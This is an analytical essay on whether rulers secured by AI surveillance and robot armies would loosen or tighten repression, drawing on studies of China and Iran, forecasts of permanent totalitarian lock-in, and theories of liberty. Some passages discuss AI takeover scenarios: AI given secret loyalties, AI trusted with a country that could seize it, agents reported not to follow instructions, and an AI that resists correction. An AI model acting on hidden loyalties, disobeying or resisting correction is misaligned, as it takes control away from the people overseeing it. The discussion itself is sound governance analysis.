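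Some people protest even when they believe the government is watching them. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) reports interviews with protesters against an oil pipeline in Uganda, all of whom assumed they were under extensive surveillance. One had changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line. Surveillance may not have caused the noises, and the interviews leave out anyone who stayed home because they suspected they were being watched.

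Reactions may also depend on what people think a system is for. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) treats the public as weighing a measure's risks against its benefits, and includes people's awareness that the state wants to control them in that calculation. The same camera is easier to accept if it seems to be there to catch burglars than if it seems to be there to watch critics.

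### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that having to guess who a government's opponents are before they act will always limit what AI can do for a dictator. A system that scores people by risk needs a threshold for action. A low threshold leads the police to harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high one leads them to miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "calibration dilemma".

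The dilemma is worst when opponents are rare, for example when 100 of a million people are real opponents and a system judges opponents and non-opponents with the same accuracy.

| Accuracy | Opponents flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 99.999% | 100 | 10 | 91% |

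At 99% accuracy, the police would have to investigate a hundred people to find one opponent. Better accuracy reduces that number a great deal, as the lower rows show. At 99.99%, half of the people flagged are opponents. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion Anastasopoulos and Lian draw from an example similar to the 99% case, that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic.

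A government could greatly reduce false alarms by combining two systems that are each 99% accurate, instead of building one that is far more accurate. The first would screen everyone, and the second would check the 10,098 people flagged, using different evidence, such as bank records in place of messages. About 98 opponents and 100 innocent people would remain. This fails if both systems make the same mistakes, such as misreading the same joke. Human review is slow, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say, and checking 10,098 people used to take a large staff, but software that could read each person's file in detail would remove much of that delay.

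Their better argument is that surveillance can only become so accurate. People who know that the police are looking for certain words stop using them, so a system trained on past dissidents misses new ones. Local officials hide bad news or invent threats, depending on what their superiors want to hear, and companies exaggerate what their products can do. People who protest often have not decided to a week beforehand, so even a perfect reading of everyone's messages could not reveal their intention. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is much better at confirming the identity of a known suspect than at picking unknown ones out of a crowd.

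A government that can respond quickly enough once people start to organise does not have to predict who will protest. It can also respond mildly, for example by refusing someone a train ticket for a day. The police lose almost nothing if that person turns out to be harmless, so they can tolerate many more mistakes than if they had to arrest everyone they suspected.

How many mistakes a ruler will accept depends on how much they harm him. Let H be the harm he expects from leaving a real opponent alone, and C the harm he expects from punishing an innocent person, mainly through backlash. If someone has a probability p of being an opponent, the ruler's expected harm is pH if he leaves that person alone and (1 − p)C if he punishes them. He punishes them if p is greater than C/(C + H). The numbers that follow are made up.

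| Ruler's situation | H | C | He acts if the chance exceeds | Least accurate system in the table above that he would act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ruler | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 99.9% |
| Backlash matters a tenth as much | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 99% |
| Opponents matter a tenth as much | 100 | 20 | 17% | 99.99% |
| Both matter a tenth as much | 100 | 2 | 2% | 99.9% |

A ruler who no longer feared backlash would use a crude system and accept thousands of false alarms, while one who no longer feared his opponents would act only when he was fairly sure that someone opposed him. Robot soldiers would reduce both fears, because his opponents and the angry relatives of innocent people he punished are dangerous for the same reason. His standard of proof might then stay the same. If neither group could harm him at all, he would have only his other motives for repression.

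### Health codes and the end of zero-Covid

From 2020, during the pandemic, a health code on each person's phone in China showed green, yellow or red, and the colour determined whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. Liu, in *Digital Governance, Dataveillance, and Participatory Panopticon*, found that in these years tracking personal data overtook cameras as a method of surveillance, and that officials used surveillance more to predict and prevent events than to explain past ones.

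The codes were sometimes wrong, and people who got a red one by error often had no workable way to appeal. Officials also abused the codes. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' money, and local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. The depositors wanted their savings back and were not trying to overthrow the government. Confining them took only a few keystrokes, which helps to explain why officials did it over a dispute about bank accounts. Depositors still gathered in Henan that July, and the protest ended in violence.

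In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against the pandemic restrictions, many holding up blank sheets of paper so that there was no text to censor. On 7 December the government relaxed the restrictions more than at any time since the pandemic began. The police then detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the policy reversal as "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people rebel and then suddenly loosens it.

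The protests were only part of the reason for the change, since the restrictions were also hurting the economy and had become very hard to administer. To the extent that the protests did matter, they count against the idea that a secure government relaxes its control. Hundreds of millions of people got their freedom of movement back partly because the government was nervous, and a government with nothing to fear from crowds could have kept the codes for as long as it found them useful.

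### Iran, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested over her headscarf, died in the custody of Iran's morality police, and protests under the slogan "Women, Life, Freedom" spread across the country. The government then installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, women kept defying the code in public. Most of them were no more dangerous to the state than Xu's petitioners, but the code is a religious rule and a symbol of the regime, so Iran's leaders had reasons to enforce it that did not depend on the risk of revolt.

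New protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025. In January they became the largest since the 1979 revolution, with millions of people on the streets in all 31 provinces. Surveillance cameras did not prevent them. Facial recognition is useful against a few hundred organisers, but not much use against millions of people who go out on the same evening, because the police cannot arrest them all and everyone knows it.

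Iran's regime survived the January 2026 protests because enough armed men kept shooting protesters, whereas Ceaușescu fell because his army stopped shooting. Security forces fired live ammunition, and foreign militias helped them. Nobody has established how many people died, and Novak (2026), in *Six Months After Iran’s January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll*, still described the number as uncertain in July. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have passed 30,000, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* cites estimates of 35,000 to 40,000. Even a much lower figure would make this one of the worst massacres of protesters in modern times.

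Israeli and American airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and the regime survived that too. Repression continued after the protests ended. In October, Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) described "a new era of repression". On 8 November the judiciary announced that it had hanged three men over the January protests, and a rights group counted at least 121 people sentenced to death (Rad, 2026, *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount*).

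Anastasopoulos and Lian treat Iran as evidence of the limits of AI surveillance. It may only show the limits of Iran's system, which was newer and cruder than China's and faced a much angrier population. The history fits Hume fairly well, since the rulers were most violent when they were in the most danger, and they hunted protesters during a war that gave them plenty to fear. It also shows what a government may do when surveillance is its main protection and fails. A country can have several quiet years, with a modest number of political arrests, and then thousands of deaths in a few days, so a forecast based on the quiet years would have missed most of the harm.

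### One ruler, many counties

None of these studies covers a regime that AI has made secure. The Chinese studies also compare counties or cities under the same national leaders, so even with better data, these comparisons could not detect a uniform nationwide change in policy. If the Golden Shield had made the Communist Party feel safer, and the party had responded by treating dissidents less harshly everywhere, counties with and without the system would have benefited equally, and comparing them would have missed the change.

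Xu treats county leaders as small dictators, since they control their own budgets and need to prevent protests. But a county leader risks losing a promotion, not being overthrown by a crowd, and his superiors will go on judging him by the number of protests however safe they feel themselves. The studies show that when repression becomes easier and superiors see the same threat as before, officials arrest more people, at least for a few years, and hold down protest with fewer police. They don't show whether the leaders at the top would relax control if the threat disappeared, which would require comparing whole countries.

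Comparing countries would give weak evidence, because only a few dozen have advanced surveillance and they differ in so many other ways. The most useful evidence might come from the counties where Xu's prisoner numbers converged. If arrests there fell because the police had run out of dissidents, researchers could check whether anything else had loosened by then, such as the censorship of local news or the treatment of petitioners. They would need records from after 2017 and a way to separate the effect of the cameras from that of Xi's nationwide tightening.

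## Forecasts and scenarios of permanent rule backed by advanced AI

Several economists and AI researchers have asked what would happen under a dictator who could not lose power. They call this kind of permanence a lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that is very hard to change once reached. Every dictator on record could have lost power, so these forecasts rely on reasoning from past dictatorships, economic incentives and human psychology rather than on direct observation. Their probabilities are guesses.

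### Keeping one ruler's wishes in force

A ruler's wishes seldom outlive him for long, because his successors have their own goals. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can, could remove this limit. A ruler could record his goals in great detail, or store an AI system that shared them, and leave machines to carry them out. They think an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

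Part of the argument rests on ordinary computer engineering. Suppose storage corrupts one in a million bits each year, and a government keeps five copies of a one-gigabyte file, which has 8 billion bits. Once a year it compares the copies and restores each bit to the majority version. An error survives only if at least three copies have the same bit corrupted in the same year, which would happen somewhere in the file about once in 12 million years. With nine copies, an error would survive about once in a billion billion years.

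These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so a programmer who altered all nine at once would defeat the scheme. Storage also preserves only the wording. An order to punish insults to the leader does not settle whether a joke in a future art form counts as one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original minds available, as AI systems or as simulations of human brains, and asking them new questions. The government could also reset its AI systems regularly to keep their goals from drifting.

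The institution would still have to defend itself, and Finnveden and colleagues expect it to last if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and arm it. They don't predict how a ruler would use it, since the same methods could preserve a bill of rights or a tyranny. But a ruler who locked in his goals early would also lock in his prejudices, including any he might have outgrown.

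### Forecasts of lasting totalitarian rule

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Bryan Caplan, the economist who reviewed Wintrobe's book, discusses governments such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, which killed over 100 million civilians. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. If he is right, making such a ruler safer would remove the motive for only a small part of his violence.

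Soviet history gives Caplan some support, because the Communist Party kept power for 38 years after Stalin's death with far fewer executions. However, people who remembered Stalin's terror may have needed less intimidation to obey.

Writing on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that the Soviet Union became milder after Stalin's death, and China after Mao's. He does not think security softened them. He thinks a totalitarian state can last only if each new generation of leaders believes in it. But while freer countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn weakens their belief. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, toured farms in Canada in 1983, two years before he became the Soviet leader.

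Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the problem of succession, and about world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from. Advanced AI could solve the succession problem by serving as the successor. It could also make the scientific discoveries the ruler needs, so that nobody in his government would have to study abroad.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more (Econlib (2008)). 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, and its newsletter *Why Orwell would hate AI* puts it at "much less than 1%". The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% a century if spread evenly over ten centuries. But he counts only world governments, and a risk that depends on AI would probably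 not be spread evenly.

80,000 Hours reached its estimate by multiplying the chances of several steps. A totalitarian regime has to exist, gain control of much of the world and then entrench itself. It could gain control by conquest, or by taking over a great power or a future world government. If a dictator tries to entrench himself when technology makes this possible, 80,000 Hours gives him a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If that chance were 50%, the estimate would be ten times higher.

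Neither forecast tests whether a secure ruler would loosen control. 80,000 Hours defines totalitarianism by the complete subservience of the population and cites twentieth-century crimes to support its fears. This definition excludes a permanent ruler who left people alone, as well as one who mostly ignored them while they starved.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* covers a wider range of rulers, since the group that seizes power might have any ideology or none. But the report is mostly about how a group could seize power, and less about how it would govern. Davidson's separate article on what sort of person might seize power contains arguments for both loosening and tightening control.

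### Reasons to loosen control

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson suggests that cruel people are often cruel because they benefit from it. He argues that someone who already led the world, with advanced technology and abundant resources, would have less to gain by mistreating others and might behave better once his power was secure. This agrees with the simple model in which a ruler weighs threats to his power against the drawbacks of repression, and stops repressing when the threat disappears if he has no other motive.

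Wealth could also make even a selfish ruler generous. Suppose that doubling his own wealth is worth 99 times as much to him as doubling the wealth of all his subjects, and that this ratio stays the same however rich everyone is. He then does best by giving his subjects 1% of what the country produces. The table shows what this would mean for them if the population did not change.

| Country's output | Average income of the subjects |
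|---|---|
| The same as today | 1% of today's |
| 10 times today's | 10% of today's |
| 100 times today's | The same as today's |
| 1,000 times today's | 10 times today's |

If a ruler cared only slightly about his subjects, they would starve at today's output, but if machines made the country a hundred times richer, the same slight concern would keep them as well off as they are now. This is true only if the ruler can have enough of what he wants for himself. If he wanted as many spaceships as possible, each hospital would still mean fewer spaceships, so growing richer would not make him more generous.

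A ruler can feed and house everyone and still forbid them to criticise him. Freedom of speech would depend more directly on his preferences, because he could allow or suppress it with almost no risk or effort.

A dictator who took power with AI might have tastes no worse than the average person's. Past dictators usually rose by intrigue and by dominating other people. Taking power with AI might require less of both, and more technical understanding and foresight. Davidson also thinks that human values are fairly predictable, because most people like ordinary things such as happiness, games, love and friendship. But average values are not very reassuring. In many countries, large numbers of ordinary people want the police to punish anyone who insults their religion, and most of them have never had the power to impose this.

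### Reasons to tighten control

Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person would be worse than one by an AI system, largely because of who would attempt it. He expects people willing to seize power to be more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). If 2% of people had these traits strongly and were 20 times as likely as everyone else to seize power, about 29% of those who seized it would have the traits. If they were 100 times as likely, the share would be about 67%.

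These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how selection could strongly favor ruthless people without making a decent ruler impossible. Even if AI halved their advantage, ruthless people could still be far more common among those who seized power than among the public.

Davidson is particularly concerned about sadism and revenge, motives that security would not remove. A new ruler would remember the people who had recently tried to stop him. Punishing them would no longer provoke a dangerous reaction, and surveillance would make them easy to find.

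Permanence could also make small dangers matter more. A ruler who wants a 95% chance of lasting ten years can accept about a 1 in 200 risk of losing power each year, but only about 1 in 20,000 if he wants the same chance of lasting a thousand years. A discussion club that an ordinary dictator would ignore might then seem worth closing. This applies only to a ruler who expects to live that long or cares what happens long after his death. Closing the club would also make him safer only if it added to the risk, which it wouldn't if all the remaining danger came from a foreign power.

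*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay about how weapons shape governments, suggests that mass protests may become easy to ignore while single hackers or saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. A ruler in that position could allow large marches and still want to monitor every skilled programmer, even at home.

The essay also links the rise of democracy to gunpowder, which let armies of ordinary men defeat knights, and warns that drones could reverse this. A reader commenting on the essay objected that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the dominance of knights by about 1500, centuries before most democracies appeared. Stalin needed millions of soldiers but gave them no say in government. So being useful in war has not reliably made people free, although it has given rulers a reason to keep them alive.

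### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government has reason to look after its people because it earns money from their work and because they can threaten its hold on power. They predict that AI will weaken both reasons and leave most people like citizens of a badly run oil state. The curse is the loss of any incentive to invest in people once machines produce the wealth. For example, governments would have no financial reason to pay for schools, because educated workers would no longer bring in more tax. Oil-rich governments already tend to repress more than others, but they still need some workers and will eventually run out of oil.

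*The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

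Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend money on ordinary people when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to the throne in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and he built roads, schools and clinics while his army fought the rebels. President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea could have afforded Oman's clinics, but he has faced coup plots and no comparable popular revolt. The contrast is evidence against relying on abundance to make a ruler generous.

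Fear can therefore make rulers generous as well as cruel, as King Abdullah's spending in 2011 also suggests. A ruler with nothing to fear might repress people less but also spend less on them. Qaboos kept spending for decades after the Dhofar rebellion ended, so generosity might outlast the danger that prompted it. But Omanis could still rebel, and when they protested in 2011 he promised 50,000 new jobs.

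Drago and Laine do not expect the threat of revolt to protect people in an AI-secured autocracy, because surveillance and drones could defeat almost any uprising. Even a government that had bought off its people could return to repression. The argument explains incentives well, but it leaves out the possibility that a ruler likes his people or wants foreigners to admire the country. Those motives would have to replace the need for tax revenue and the fear of revolt, which now restrain rulers.

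### Threats that would remain

A foreign rival could still defeat a ruler whose own people had no means of removing him. Rivalry might restrain him if he wanted to attract foreign scientists or avoid an alliance against him. It could also make him harsher because he would look for the enemy's helpers at home, as Stalin may have done under the threat from Germany and Japan. Drago and Laine add that competition discourages generosity, because a country that taxed its AI industry to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that put all the money into more AI.

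Rulers might also depend on the population more than these scenarios suppose. One critic of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that no number of robots could secure mines and factories against a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or drive out nearly everyone. On this view, even a ruler secured by AI needs enough public acceptance to prevent sabotage, and so has some reason to treat people well. That reason would be weakest where wealth came from a few mines and data centres that machines could guard, and it would disappear if the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the people living around them.

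A ruler's old age would remain a problem unless AI solved it. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, hoping to live longer, spent millions in public money on a probiotic yoghurt drink. He resigned in 2019 in favour of a successor he had picked, but kept the chairmanship of the country's security council. Amid violent unrest in January 2022, his successor took that post too. An AI successor that worked as intended would have no ambitions of its own, but the ruler could not find out whether it worked, because it would take over only after he died.

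While the ruler lived, the engineers who ran the AI could betray him, for instance by giving it secret loyalties, a risk Davidson and colleagues warn about. He might remove the engineers while he was strong, as rulers in Sudduth's account purge officers whose power they expect to grow. He could also have AI systems do the engineers' jobs, but then no person could check those systems.

That would leave the AI as a threat. Anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with the means to take the country for itself, and would have few people to oversee it, since he used AI to avoid depending on people. Current AI agents do not always obey instructions, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 after investigating agents built by OpenAI. If AI systems conquered a country and handed it over, that would be some evidence that they were obedient, but weaker evidence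 of how later versions would behave after decades in charge of the ruler's army.

A ruler could also lose power gradually without anyone disobeying him. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud asks how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. A ruler kept in power by AI would rely on it to learn what was happening and what choices he had. If he approved nearly all of its recommendations, his wish to loosen or tighten control might make little difference.

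An autocrat would probably tighten control over AI even if he loosened his other controls. If a rival AI system was among the few things that could still remove him, he would have strong reasons to forbid anyone else to own one. 80,000 Hours expects an entrenched regime to monitor the technological progress of anyone who might challenge it, at home or abroad. The autocrat could search every large computer in the country while allowing free speech, free worship and open borders.

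### Acting before power is secure

Safeguards would have to be in place before any ruler became impossible to remove, since that ruler could then undo them. Drago and Laine consider democracy the most important safeguard. They cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway has saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Norway's leaders, even with an oil fund, always needed voters, civil servants and soldiers to accept their authority, so they could not have cancelled an election. A prime minister with an obedient robot army could cancel one without that acceptance.

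Governments could also agree to monitor the development of advanced AI everywhere and to build in ways of shutting systems down remotely. 80,000 Hours discusses this as a way to stop a dictator from getting or using dangerous AI. Caplan objects that measures against global catastrophes could create an institution that a totalitarian movement would want to capture. 80,000 Hours agrees that this danger is real but does not know how to weigh it against the benefits.

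Another proposal is to share control of powerful AI so widely that no one can use it against everyone else. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, argues that this would work only under two conditions. Many different people must control AI at every stage of its development, and each new generation of AI must be too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. The essay argues that neither condition is likely to hold, because the most advanced systems need supercomputers, companies have good reasons not to give them away, and sharing them would also arm criminals and terrorists.

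A narrower version would require several institutions, such as a parliament, a court and the army, to jointly approve the most dangerous uses of AI. Yarvin's shareholders, each with a piece of the master key, are an extreme example. This avoids handing AI to criminals, but the key-holders could conspire, or one could threaten the rest.

Developers could instead build AI that refuses orders to help seize power, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends. A robot army that refused to fire on a parliament would restore some of the protection that the Viscount of Orte gave the Protestants of Bayonne by refusing to have them killed. But an AI that refused only unlawful orders would be easy to get around, because a government can change the law. Hitler's government murdered scores of its opponents between 30 June and 2 July 1934 and passed a law on 3 July declaring the killings legal.

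The AI would therefore have to defend people's freedoms even against a change in the law. *By Strong Default* points out that such a system must also resist the people who would normally correct it, so any mistake in its instructions might be permanent. It might, for instance, treat a legitimate new constitution as a coup and block it. One reader of the essay proposed first building an AI researcher that accepts correction and having it design the AI that does not. But whoever controlled the researcher could decide which freedoms the final AI would defend.

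## Whether freedom granted by an irremovable ruler is freedom

Suppose a ruler whom nobody can remove does loosen control. People in his country criticise him, worship as they like, form clubs and travel abroad, and the police hardly ever trouble them. Some philosophers would call them free, because nobody stops them from doing what they choose. Others would not, because these people can do what they choose only as long as the ruler lets them.

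### Berlin's liberal-minded despot

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), the best-known account of freedom as being left alone, defines "negative" liberty as the area within which a person can act without interference by others. "Positive" liberty comes from the wish to be one's own master, and it depends on who governs. Berlin concludes that negative liberty is compatible with some kinds of autocracy, because a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a good deal of it. He adds that a democracy could take much of it away.

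Berlin thought that self-government might, on the whole, protect civil liberties better than a despot would, but he considered this a question of fact that the meaning of "liberty" could not settle. Hume's and Kant's claims about secure kings concern the same question.

Only interference by other people reduces negative liberty, and Berlin says poverty can count as coercion if other people's arrangements keep a person poor. A ruler who owned the machines that did all the country's work and let people starve would be interfering with them, even if he otherwise left them alone, because his guards would be keeping them away from the food.

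Berlin also rejects the idea that liberty means being able to do whatever one wishes. By that definition, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to stop wanting what he forbids. A ruler whose propaganda worked so well that he never had to ban anything would not have made people free in Berlin's sense.

### Living at another's discretion

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses an old Roman example to argue that being left alone is not enough to make someone free. In the Persuasion interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes a slave whose master is kindly, gullible and happy to let him do almost anything. The Romans considered this slave unfree because he still had a master and did everything with that master's permission.

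Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner have revived this view, which philosophers call republican. It holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her at their own discretion. Pettit applies it to the American colonies. In 1766 the British parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but declared at the same time that it could pass any laws for them it liked. On the republican view, the colonists were treated better that year but were still not free, because parliament kept its power over them.

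The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who gradually learns his master's moods and so gets into trouble less often. If freedom were only the absence of interference, he would become freer as he learned, which republicans find absurd. The subjects of an AI-secured ruler might likewise avoid punishment by learning what was safe to say.

Skinner, in *Liberty as Independence* (2025), argues that people who live under an enlightened despot never act on their own will alone, because everything they do depends on his permission, spoken or silent. The republican remedy is to reduce the master's power instead of improving his character. People who cannot remove their ruler cannot do this, but he could do it himself, for example by programming his robot army to enforce a bill of rights against everyone, himself included, and then destroying every means of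 changing the program. Republicans who think power stops being arbitrary when reliable, publicly known rules control it might call his people free, but those who think people must share in controlling the power over them would not. If he had secretly kept a password for changing the program, both groups would call the people unfree.

### Carter and Kramer's reply

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty, think it can already explain most of what is wrong with having a master. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, measures freedom by the combinations of things a person can do, together or one after another. A man might be able to print a pamphlet against the ruler or attend his daughter's wedding next month, but not both. Domination removes many such combinations, so a slave who stays out of trouble by flattery is less free than someone who doesn't need to flatter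 anyone.

Carter and Kramer also weigh each possible interference by how likely it would be if the person tried the action. Kramer imagines a shy recluse who is strong enough to dominate all his neighbours but firmly unwilling to do so. In Kramer's view, the recluse's strength hardly reduces his neighbours' freedom, but republicans would have to say that it severely reduces their freedom.

An irremovable ruler who leaves people alone is a little like this recluse, though he has probably fought for power and still runs a police force. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) argue in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that a kindly owner's slave is almost as free as anyone else only if the owner is extremely unlikely ever to interfere, to sell him, or to die without arranging his release. They call this case wildly unrealistic. AI might make part of it more realistic, since a ruler could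 leave behind a system that carried out his promises after his death.

Carter and Shnayderman argue that if the bare possibility of interference destroyed freedom, nobody would be free. A man's wife could stab him in his sleep, but that does not make him her slave. They direct this example at the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini, who count any possible constraint, lawful or not, as a loss of freedom. Pettit can answer that the wife would face punishment, so she lacks the unchecked power he objects to. That answer works less well against the possibility that some group will seize the state, which no constitution can rule out.

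Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that people escape domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it, and that a people with that much power could also dominate any one person. This suggests that citizens of a democracy are not wholly free in the republican sense either, though people under an irremovable ruler also lack the power to resist their government.

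Carter and Kramer's approach also gives a reason to prefer democracy. Suppose five institutions must all agree to ban a newspaper, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance of a ban is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a single ruler with the same inclinations. Real institutions influence one another, so the true gap is smaller, but it could still be large.

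### One person in a thousand

Suppose a ruler can imprison anyone, and each year he imprisons 1 in every 1,000 people for a year. How free his subjects are depends a lot on how he chooses the prisoners.

| Whom he imprisons | Yearly risk for someone who keeps quiet | Yearly risk for someone who criticises him |
|---|---|---|
| People picked at random | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Half of his critics, who are 2 people in every 1,000 | 0% | 50% |
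| A tenth of a minority that makes up 1% of the population | 10% in the minority, 0% outside it | 10% in the minority, 0% outside it |

A simple count of prisoners rates all three countries as equally free, because each leaves 999 in every 1,000 people alone. The count would look even better if the threat of prison stopped everyone from criticising the ruler. Berlin's definition avoids this mistake because it depends on what people could do, whether or not they try.

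Carter and Kramer would score the three countries very differently. Where the ruler picks at random, everyone is slightly less free, with about a 6% chance of going to prison during 60 years of adult life. Where he picks critics, all 1,000 people have lost an important freedom, including the 998 who keep quiet, because none of them can criticize him and count on staying out of prison. In the third country, about 65% of the minority will go to prison at least once in ten years, and everyone else is nearly as free as before.

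Pettit and Skinner would say that all 1,000 people are unfree in all three countries, and would still be unfree if the ruler emptied his prisons. Republicans accept that domination comes in degrees, but they measure it by what the ruler could do to people, not by how often he does it.

The republican score therefore does not show that the minority is in far more danger than its neighbours. Carter and Shnayderman raise this objection to List and Valentini using the USA Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the American government's security powers. They compare its effect on a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota with its effect on a devout Muslim student of nuclear physics from Pakistan. The weakness of Carter and Kramer's score is that it requires a forecast of how the ruler will behave, which for a permanent ruler would have to cover many decades.

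### Permission the ruler can withdraw

Rulers have sometimes let people keep a freedom long after those people lost the means to defend it. French Protestants had worshipped at the king's discretion for 56 years, since losing their fortresses, when Louis XIV drove them out. Louis lost subjects by ending that freedom, but an AI-secured ruler who closed his borders and did not need workers could end it and lose almost nothing. Carter and Kramer would count that against him too, because people are more likely to do something when they lose nothing by it.

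People who know that permission may not last have reason not to use it. In the spring of 1957 Mao Zedong encouraged people to criticise the Communist Party. That summer he reversed himself, and the party branded more than 500,000 people "rightists", sending many of them to labour camps. Their criticism had shown the party whom to punish. Software that stored and read everything people wrote would let a ruler punish them decades later for criticism he had once allowed.

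Suppose a woman wants to publish a criticism of her ruler, but thinks prison would be 200 times as bad as publishing would be good. She should keep quiet if the chance of ever being imprisoned for it is above 0.5%. A ruler with a 0.1% chance each year of turning against past critics has about a 5% chance of doing so within 50 years, ten times her limit.

Skinner makes a stronger claim in *A Third Concept of Liberty* (London Review of Books, 2002). He argues that merely knowing that one depends on a ruler's goodwill limits one's choices, even if the ruler never gives any sign of a threat. He draws on the Roman historian Tacitus, who described how people under the emperors avoided any remark that might sound like a reproach, praised whatever the emperor already wanted to do, and in time became servile. But Tacitus was describing particular emperors, several of whom killed people for less than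 a reproach.

Xu's experiment with Chinese students gives Skinner some support, but Chen and Zhan found that the effect of new surveillance wore off. If a ruler left critics alone for thirty years, many of his subjects might speak freely.

Fear can also be out of proportion to the danger. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) asks whether women who avoid jogging at dusk are unfree if an attack is unlikely. Carter and Kramer's approach implies that someone who overestimates a danger has a freedom she does not use, while someone who estimates it correctly has partly lost that freedom. An irremovable ruler's subjects could hardly tell whether they were overestimating the danger, since that would depend on what he did years later. If they kept quiet or hid their views (preference falsification), he might take their silence for contentment.

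### Mistakes and changes of mind

A ruler who wishes his people well can still do them great harm. In July 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the campaign. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign, and the famine it caused killed tens of millions of people. By 1962 the disaster had weakened Mao enough for his colleagues to undo the worst of his policies. An irremovable ruler would not have to give way to anyone. Better information might keep him from misjudging the grain supply, but he could still be wrong about what is good for people.

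A mild ruler may also turn harsh through age, illness or grief, or hand over to someone harsher. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this each year. If a coup, revolt or election has a 10% chance each year of ending harsh rule, the country spends about 9% of its years under it in the long run. If only a ruler's change of heart can end it, with a 1% chance each year, the figure rises to 50%. If harsh rulers never relent, there is about a 40% chance that permanent harsh rule will begin within 50 years. So permanence matters on Carter and Kramer's view as well, even if the ruler is mild today.

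A ruler could lock in his mild policies to reduce the risk that the freedoms he grants are later withdrawn. But if the locked-in rules forbade some harmless religion, its followers could not get the ban lifted by petitioning him or waiting for a successor.

### Mild rule compared with harsh rule

A mild permanent ruler is still better than a harsh one. When Stalin's successors began to empty the camps in 1953, Soviet citizens gained no more say in their government, so in republican terms the released prisoners were still subject to arbitrary power. But they could go home to their families, and on any plausible theory that was more than a minor improvement.

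Laborde (2025), in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, criticises the republican tradition on similar grounds. She argues that writers who saw dependence as the chief evil of slavery badly underestimated its horrors, since owners could sell people, break up their families and kill them. On the other side, the former slave Frederick Douglass wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Both can be right, since Douglass could hate having a master and still have good reason to prefer a master who did not whip him.

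Permanence makes the difference between mild and harsh rule matter more. In early 1953 the Soviet Union held roughly 1 in 75 of its people in camps. A permanent ruler who did the same in a country of 100 million would hold about 1.3 million prisoners at any time, while one who imprisoned 1 in 1,000 would hold 100,000. Over a century, the milder ruler would spare people more than 120 million years of imprisonment, and the total would keep growing for as long as the regime lasted.

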